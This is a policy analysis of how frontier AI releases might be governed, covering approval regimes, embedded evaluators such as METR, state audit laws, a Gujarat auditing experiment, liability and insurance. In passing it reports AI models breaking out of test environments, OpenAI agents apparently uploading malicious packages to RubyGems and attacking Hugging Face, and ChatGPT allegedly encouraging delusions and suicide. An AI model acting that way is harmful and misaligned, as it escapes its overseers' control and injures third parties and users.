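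A drug keeps the same active ingredient after the FDA approves it, but an AI developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or change its instructions every week, and customers can then build it into products that the regulator has never seen. A regulator that required approval for every change would be overwhelmed, but if it required none, a company could get a weak version approved and then make it more capable. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA partly solves this problem by letting a manufacturer get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without applying again. This works best when the manufacturer can predict the effects of a change, which developers of frontier models often can't.

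There is also no agreed trial for an AI model. If 500 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of similar patients will have it. In the worked example, a regulator would need to know whether the chance of a catastrophe was below 0.58%. But a model has only one general release, so the regulator can't estimate that chance from 500 independent releases. Testers can ask the model the same dangerous question 500 times, but they can't sample how criminals will use it next year. Unlike diseases, attackers also study safeguards and look for ways around them.

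Companies may try to get around the tests too. Mowshowitz suspects that a determined developer could manipulate any risk report a law might specify. He complains that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Carpenter and Ezell hope that experience with lighter rules and better testing methods will eventually make approval more practical, and Belfield's gradual approach would allow for that.

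Speed is another difficulty. Belfield expected only a few companies to train frontier models, once or twice a year each. At the current pace, the lead on Epoch AI's index would typically change hands about six times during a ten-month review. If all American companies faced the same wait, none would gain an advantage over the others, but their internal models could get most of a year ahead of those available to the public. That would slow the spread of benefits and leave outsiders less able to prepare for attacks by the newer models.

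Drug companies can tolerate long reviews partly because patents and other exclusive rights let them sell a new medicine for years without competition from direct copies. US law extends some patents to make up for time lost in trials and review. An AI developer gets no comparable protection, so each month of delay takes up a much larger part of its product's useful life. If Congress compensated developers for waiting by granting them exclusive rights to an AI capability, it would concentrate power in companies that critics already distrust.

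The comparison with drug approval works best for open-weight models. They are published on a definite date, the developer can't reverse the release, and the regulator can examine the exact file that people will download, although users can modify it later. A longer review would be easier to justify for these models than for a hosted model, which the company can restrict the day after release. But an American approval rule would bind Meta and OpenAI without stopping the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek from publishing their models.

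## Outside auditors and who pays them

The law Amodei proposed in November would let licensed outsiders test models in place of a government agency. Outsiders already test many frontier models before release, but they do so at the developer's invitation and cannot block a release.

An outside tester can influence a release by informing the people who decide, by publishing a disagreement with them, or by stopping the release. Informing them is enough when the developer doesn't know about a flaw and would want to fix it. If the developer knows about the flaw and releases the model anyway because it would lose too much by waiting, the tester has to change what the developer stands to lose. A published disagreement can do that by alerting customers, journalists and attorneys general, though often only after the release. If the developer doesn't mind the criticism, it will hold back the model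 only if someone has the power to stop the release.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who can end it | What the tester can do | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Taxpayers | The government, or a developer that withholds its models | Inform, and publish some results | Tests models regularly |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | Depends on the evaluator; METR's policy is to take no fee | The developer | Inform and, at the higher levels of access, publish | Work has begun at Anthropic; OpenAI has announced a first phase |
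| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else | Inform, with some publication of results | Audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A company that wants an audit | That company | The company; the state can also remove an auditor's official status | Inform the company | Signed; main deadlines are in 2028 and 2029 |
| White House accord | Apparently the company | Apparently the company | The company | Inform the company and its board | Six companies have signed |

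### Public testers without a veto

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on developers for money, so no company can punish it by cutting its funding. But it isn't a regulator and has no legal power to make developers hand over a model or delay a release. Developers remain responsible for their own release decisions.

The institute's testing can still make a model safer. In September 2025 OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, which had led to fixes. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because repairing a safeguard costs much less than postponing a launch. Cooperation would be harder if the institute found a problem with no quick fix. The institute also depends on developers for early access to their next models, which may make it reluctant to embarrass them in public.

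CAISI, its American counterpart, has no veto either. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 off the market in June with export controls, which CAISI doesn't administer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei argued that the industry should improve its most capable models more slowly. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Embedded evaluators are outside testers with standing, employee-level access to a developer's models and staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, the only one of the three steps it could take alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

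Agreeing on terms was harder. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on October 15 it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of architecture could matter, because a change in it may make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

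Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. That may be more useful than formal access. Staff at OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and an outsider who talked with them informally might have heard about those signs and asked more questions.

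Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators, and in October METR was the only one at the highest level. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's permission to publish, and if Anthropic refuses, it can inform the company but not the public. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. OpenAI followed in November with the four groups it had chosen, including METR.

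METR's policy has been to refuse payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It relies mainly on donations, so it has little income to lose by criticising Anthropic, but it could lose its access. Reuters notes that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

METR's six employees also have limited time to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says they will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. In July, Anthropic's own staff reviewed 141,000 test runs to find break-ins by its models. At five minutes per run, reviewing that many would take METR's six employees about 49 weeks of full-time work. In practice they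 would use software to pick out suspicious runs, but then they would need to know that it was selecting the right ones.

Even with perfect information, METR couldn't stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision for this reason. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor can follow known steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Evaluators embedded in an AI company have none of these powers.

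### The audits that states have written into law

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this delay gives developers time to build their compliance programmes.

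The law's official summary, on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), lists rules on auditors' access, record keeping and publishing results. These rules should help Illinois avoid a weakness in California's SB 53, under which the state depends on companies and whistleblowers to report violations. An Illinois auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

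But an annual audit will seldom affect a particular release. At the current pace, the lead on Epoch AI's index would change about seven times between audits. Illinois, like California, also lets developers write their own safety frameworks, and a vague one would make the audit easier to pass. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the law. Anthropic also backed it. Both companies may expect to pass, and they may also sincerely want their rivals to face the same check.

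California enacted two audit laws on September 9, but neither requires companies to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets an auditor accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors who have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings.

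An earlier draft of the law, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private organisations approved by the attorney general certify models as safe and withdraw certificates from those that no longer qualified. If a certified model hurt someone, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. That would have given companies a strong reason to get audited, but also to look for the most lenient auditor. Under the final law, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

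AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who audits a company's compliance with state AI law must be on a public register. Auditors may not assess their own work, and anyone who had a relevant job at the company within the past year may not take part in the audit. The auditor must describe any gaps in the access it received and keep its records for ten years. The report goes to the company, so a regulator might never see it.

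The legislature also weakened one of the bill's main protections. An early version in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The law as passed only forbids them to seek or accept such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for Anthropic can therefore write a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

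The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, it raised the serious objection that AI auditing had no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord relies on private testers, rather than the government testers in Trump's June order. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It isn't clear whether any of the six companies has appointed an auditor because of it.

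A company that dismissed an inconvenient auditor would break no law. The accord still has some force, because the dismissal might annoy President Trump, whose administration showed in June that it could take a model off the market. But that pressure would depend on his relations with the company as much as on the auditor's findings.

The board committee would also differ greatly from company to company. OpenAI already has one that can halt a release. At Meta, an auditor who disagreed with management would report to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace.

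### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from Indian factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. For each audit, the auditor visited the plant three times, measured pollution in its air emissions and waste water, and reported to the regulator.

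The sample consisted of 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and the rest continued under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements properly.
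3. Staff from independent engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, tiny particles that damage the lungs. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors were falsifying them.

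These figures imply that a clean report was almost no evidence that a plant complied. Out of 100 plants, 59 exceeded the limit and auditors reported 7. Even if all 7 were violators, so were 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports. A clean report should therefore have lowered a regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where they were assigned at random and paid from the fund. This suggests that the false reports came from the auditors' incentives rather than from a lack of skill or equipment.

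The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an accurate report because Gujarat's regulator, which could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, reserved such penalties mostly for extreme violators.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. For instance, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeated measurements.

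### Applying the result to AI audits

In Illinois, the developer will hire its own auditor and can hire a different one the following year. This same arrangement did the most to corrupt the old audit system in Gujarat. California's rule against payment that depends on the result doesn't remove this problem. In Gujarat, an auditor who wanted to be hired again could guess what result the plant wanted without it being written in the contract.

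The comparison with the auditors in Gujarat is less worrying for METR, which doesn't depend on fees from the companies it evaluates and would lose much of its influence if people stopped believing it. A commercial firm that makes its living auditing several developers would be closer to those auditors. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June framework proposed using evaluators without financial ties to developers, and a system of ratings and assignment to prevent "evaluator shopping". Illinois could adopt something similar before its first audits in 2028. The state could collect the fees, assign the auditors and pay a second team to repeat part of the work, without giving anyone the power to block a model.

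Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, partly because there are so few qualified auditors. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and many other specialists have worked for a developer or hope to. If only four organisations could do the job, random assignment would still prevent a company from picking its favourite, but companies would soon know all four well. Auditors assigned to a different company every year would also keep losing the knowledge of internal systems that embedded evaluators need time to acquire.

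AI audits also have no equivalent of the particulate reading. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar results, so a large difference is evidence that one of them was careless or dishonest. But two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and paying auditors to match a second team could teach them to give the conventional answer. A second team could still check narrower claims by rerunning a sample of the tests, rereading some of the records, and finding out whether the company spent as long on testing as it promised.

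The third difficulty is access. An auditor in Gujarat could take an instrument to the chimney and measure emissions, but an AI auditor needs the developer to supply the model, the records and often the computers, and may not know what is missing. A developer could give the auditor the version of a model it plans to release without disclosing a more capable one it uses internally. Auditors can reduce this problem by publicly reporting gaps in their access, as METR can with redactions, but they can't report a gap they haven't noticed.

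Honest reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator could act on them. Illinois's $1 million penalty for a first violation, like California's, is too small to make a large developer abandon a profitable release.

### A supervisor who could stop a release

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed giving outsiders the power that embedded evaluators lack. The company would start by keeping a record of every consequential decision. Before anyone acted, it would write down who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the decision could still be undone. It would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary naming the person responsible, while the evidence and the objectors' names would stay confidential.

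Naming the person who approves a release would add little at OpenAI, where people already know that the chief executive or his delegate decides, but it would matter more for earlier decisions. In June, somebody at OpenAI advised that stopping the cybersecurity evaluation wasn't required, and the public still doesn't know who had the authority to overrule that advice. A person who expects to sign such a decision has a reason to ask another question first. The proposal is meant to avoid punishing reasonable decisions that turn out badly, because managers who feared punishment would choose whatever was easiest to defend. Reviewers would later check whether the person had disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing.

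The supervisor would be an independent team inside each company, with employee-level access. All participating companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, much as the researchers in Gujarat paid auditors centrally. The team would raise any concern with a named senior manager, then the board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The team could stop the company from starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The powers over training runs and agents would cover internal work, where release rules have little effect. The person holding these three powers would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss that person.

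Each company would also publish how long it took to build a model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. A growing gap between the two times could show that the company was starting new models before resolving questions about the last one, though it wouldn't prove that the model was dangerous. Companies would have to say in advance which checks they must finish before the next step.

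For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish their decision records, the two times, and a map of who can stop what. The supervisor would get its power later, first through a contract and eventually through law. The contract would take effect only once enough companies had signed, which addresses cases where two rivals would both prefer to wait but can't trust each other to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the contract with an arrangement among New York's banks before the United States had a central bank, in which the city's clearing house examined its members and suspended or expelled those that failed.

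The proposal's main contribution is to put the power to stop a release outside the company without first needing a new statute. OpenAI's committee has a similar power, but most of its members are also directors of the company it oversees. The contract is the proposal's weak point. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere, just when the public would need the supervisor most. A contract in which rivals agree to delay their products could also conflict with antitrust law. The independent body doesn't exist yet, and whoever appointed its members would have much of the power that companies now have over their evaluators. The supervisor also couldn't do much about open-weight models once people had downloaded them.

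Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if companies adopted the records they recommend. They also offer no evidence that the whole system would work. Their fifty historical examples, from football referees to quarantine, show that societies often give someone the power to say no, but not how often that person decides correctly.

The supervisor would also have the same reason as a drug regulator to say no too often. The proposal's fast right of appeal and limits on how long a stop can last would help. But while the proposal explicitly calls for a review of the supervisor's decisions not to act, it doesn't as explicitly require anyone to find out what the public lost from each stop.

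## Liability and insurance: paying for harm after release

The law can leave the decision with the company and make it pay for any harm its model does, instead of giving an outsider the power to stop a release. The company then has its own reason to hold back a dangerous model, and no official has to judge the model in advance.

In the worked example, a company that had to pay for all the harm would shelve the model, although delaying it would be better for society. If the company were also paid for the benefits to other people, its gains and losses would match society's and it would delay. But if it could pay at most $1 trillion for harm, it would release now even with those benefits counted, because it would expect to net $32 billion by releasing now and only $21 billion by delaying.

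### Negligence and strict liability

*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains the two basic rules courts use to decide when someone who harms a stranger must pay. Under negligence, injurers pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. Under strict liability, they pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts mainly apply strict liability to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

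Suppose courts would consider it negligent to release the model in the example without the six-month delay. The company that can pay at most 1,000 would then delay, because it would keep its profit of 3 and owe nothing if harm happened anyway, whereas releasing now would leave it with 2. Under strict liability, the same company releases immediately. But if victims would fail to prove negligence more than one time in ten, the company does better by releasing now under the negligence rule too.

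A careful company can also ignore whatever harm its care doesn't prevent. After the delay, the expected harm is still 10. If the model's benefits to others were worth 5 instead of 20, society would lose 2 even from a delayed release, but the company would still make 3. Strict liability would stop the release only if the company could pay more than 1,500 in damages.

Negligence is hard to prove against an AI developer because the evidence is inside the company. A court can order the company to hand over documents, so the Future of Life Institute (2026) goes too far in calling this an "impossible burden" for victims. But a jury would still have to decide how much testing was enough when experts disagree.

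In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law makes people pay for the harm these activities cause even if they took precautions, because the activities are uncommon and remain dangerous to others. Training a frontier model is uncommon, but a developer could reply that hundreds of millions of people use the finished models every day.

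### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) bases the choice between liability and regulation on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

For ordinary risks, an argument for liability is that a developer's staff understand its model and safeguards better than officials do. The US government had few people who could evaluate Fable 5. But intelligence agencies may know more about likely attackers, and nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe. Under liability, the company acts on its own estimate of the risks, which may be biased in its favour. In the example, a company that put each risk at a tenth of its true value would release the model immediately, even if it had to pay for all the harm.

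The clearest argument for regulation is that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Anthropic's $132 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover most accidents, but the catastrophe in the example would cost about 38 times as much. A small laboratory that publishes a model's weights might not be able to pay for even one serious attack on a hospital.

A developer may also escape a lawsuit because nobody can tell which model an attacker used. In May 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a registry where programmers download software. Independent researchers only later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI says it is investigating. A criminal who runs a downloaded model on a private computer would probably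 leave fewer clues.

Even if victims identify the model, they must show that it caused their loss. A developer could argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another model, much as Anthropic argued that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. California's courts once faced a similar problem with a drug called DES. Women harmed by the drug, which their mothers had taken during pregnancy, couldn't identify who had made the pills, so the courts divided liability among drug makers by market share. Market share would be a poor guide for AI, because a model with few users may be the one that criminals prefer.

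Shavell's remedy for injurers who sometimes escape is to charge the others more. If victims can hold the injurer liable with probability $q$ for harm $h$, damages should be

$$D = \frac{h}{q}$$

If victims can trace only one attack in five to a company's model, courts should award $500 million for each $100 million of harm in the traced attacks, so that the company also pays for the untraced ones. This works only if the company can pay the larger sum.

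Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after harm has happened, while a regulator must check everyone. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, and a regulator would have few frontier developers to check. A regulator with 500 staff costing $400,000 each would spend $200 million a year, far less than the $40 billion in expected harm that the delay avoids in the example.

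Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that the core problem is that developers don't bear the risks they create for others, and that liability addresses this directly. A country can use both liability and regulation. Shavell's tests favor liability for harm that victims can trace and companies can pay for, and regulation for catastrophes, where a company can neither pay for the harm nor learn from an earlier case.

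### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

Most injury cases against AI developers concern chatbots' effects on their own users. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. The courts would therefore have to examine a release decision years after OpenAI made it.

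One case involves a victim other than the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing OpenAI in state court, and his estate is suing in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge let both suits continue, without deciding whether OpenAI was responsible.

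OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service, which could put it outside product liability law. In an earlier case against Character Technologies, the court treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design. Developers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. That defence failed in June, when a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube over features that had harmed a child (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*). Meta expects to win on appeal.

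On October 14, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI, with many claims resembling those that Meta settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's suit over the Hugging Face attack followed in November. No known judgment has made a frontier developer pay for an attack that a stranger carried out with its model.

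Congress has several proposals to make such cases easier:

- The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue over defective designs or missing warnings, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Victims would have four years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. States could offer stronger protection, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explains in its summary.
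- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would allow both negligence and strict liability claims (Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230*).
- The AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing this about Astra after rating it Critical, so a less careful company might prefer not to test.
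- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- Another Senate draft would combine a duty of care with a federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December. The Future of Life Institute's model bill for states would help victims of catastrophes the most, since they wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

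Companies are also trying to pass the cost of harm on to their customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract can't stop an injured third party from suing the developer, but it may let the developer demand reimbursement from a customer who could not test or fix the model.

### Making near misses expensive

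Because companies can pay only a limited amount after a catastrophe, Weil proposes collecting some of the money beforehand. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones.

In the worked example, the company that can pay at most 1,000 would not pay for 40 of the 50 in expected harm from an immediate release. Suppose the same weakness also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that costs 1. To make the company bear that 40, a court would have to award punitive damages of 200 after the smaller accident, because 20% of 200 is 40.

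Such an award would be 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be 9, and would raise the company's expected cost by only 1.8. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages, so his proposal would need a considerable change in the law.

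The court would also need to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. If the true chance was 0.5% rather than 1%, the right award would be 100 rather than 200. If the court set the right award, the company would shelve the model, because it would pay for all the harm and receive few of the benefits.

A company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. If it cut the chance of the smaller accident from 20% to 2%, its expected punitive damages would fall from 40 to 4, while the expected harm from a catastrophe stayed at 50. Weil replies that the formula should give heavy weight to how much preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk. A company would then owe more for an agent that escaped its test environment than for a chatbot that gave bad financial advice. The Hugging Face attack would be an obvious candidate for higher punitive damages,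 since compensation for that break-in alone would probably be small compared with the harm such agents could do elsewhere.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). Insurance can make a company take account of losses larger than its assets, but Shavell shows that it encourages care only if insurers can see how careful the company is. In the example, a fair premium for 1,000 of cover would be 10 for immediate release and 2 for a delayed one. Delay would save 8 in premiums but cost 9 in profit, so the company would still release now. With 1,200 of cover, delay would save 9.6, so the company would wait. If the insurer couldn't tell the two releases apart, it would charge the same for both, and premiums would give the company no reason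 to wait.

The United States has required insurance for nuclear plants under the Price-Anderson Act since 1957. The system now has two layers:

1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With about 95 reactors, this comes to roughly $15.8 billion.

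The companies owe nothing beyond the total of about $16.3 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. In return, victims of a serious accident don't have to prove negligence. The second layer also gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants.

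Critics call the American cap on nuclear liability a subsidy because it spares nuclear companies the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would total ¥7.9 trillion, then about $70 billion, more than four times the cap. Supporters reply that private companies wouldn't have built the plants without a cap, and that victims can collect from a large pool instead of one bankrupt utility.

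The nuclear industry's $16.3 billion cap would be far too low for AI. A 1% chance of paying that much has an expected cost of $163 million, which wouldn't persuade the company in the example to delay its release and give up $9 billion. Anthropic could pay about eight times the cap from its cash and short-term investments, so the cap would protect it from bills it could afford. Nuclear plants also need a licence and have government inspectors, so their safety doesn't depend mainly on liability. A pool of AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear pool, but it would give them a financial reason to object to a rival's reckless release.

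### What insurers will cover

The insurance such a law would require isn't for sale. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, says specialist insurers put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the big companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it. A law requiring that much cover today could therefore amount to a ban on release.

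Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Insurers rely on few customers having accidents at the same time, but one faulty model can harm all its users at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims, as The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports.

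Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A standard form available since January 2026 excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI (National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*). By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new policies written for AI exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model. Some in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses, which would raise the objection to Price-Anderson again.

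Premiums could still reward safety on a small scale. Before they offer a policy, insurers often run simulated tests to estimate a model's error rate, and some make safeguards a condition of cover. But there is no public evidence that a frontier developer has paid a lower premium because it delayed a release or improved its safeguards. The savings would also be too small to matter. On $50 million of cover, the fair premium in the example would be $500,000 for releasing now and $100,000 for delaying, so the company would save $400,000 by delaying but give up $9 billion in profit.

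Insurance for directors and executives might influence them more, because it protects their own money if someone sues them. David Sacks, who is now on a White House AI task force, has suggested that if staff report a safety problem under September's voluntary accord, an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover the company's leaders. An executive who might lose that cover has a personal reason to fix the problem before release, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting it.
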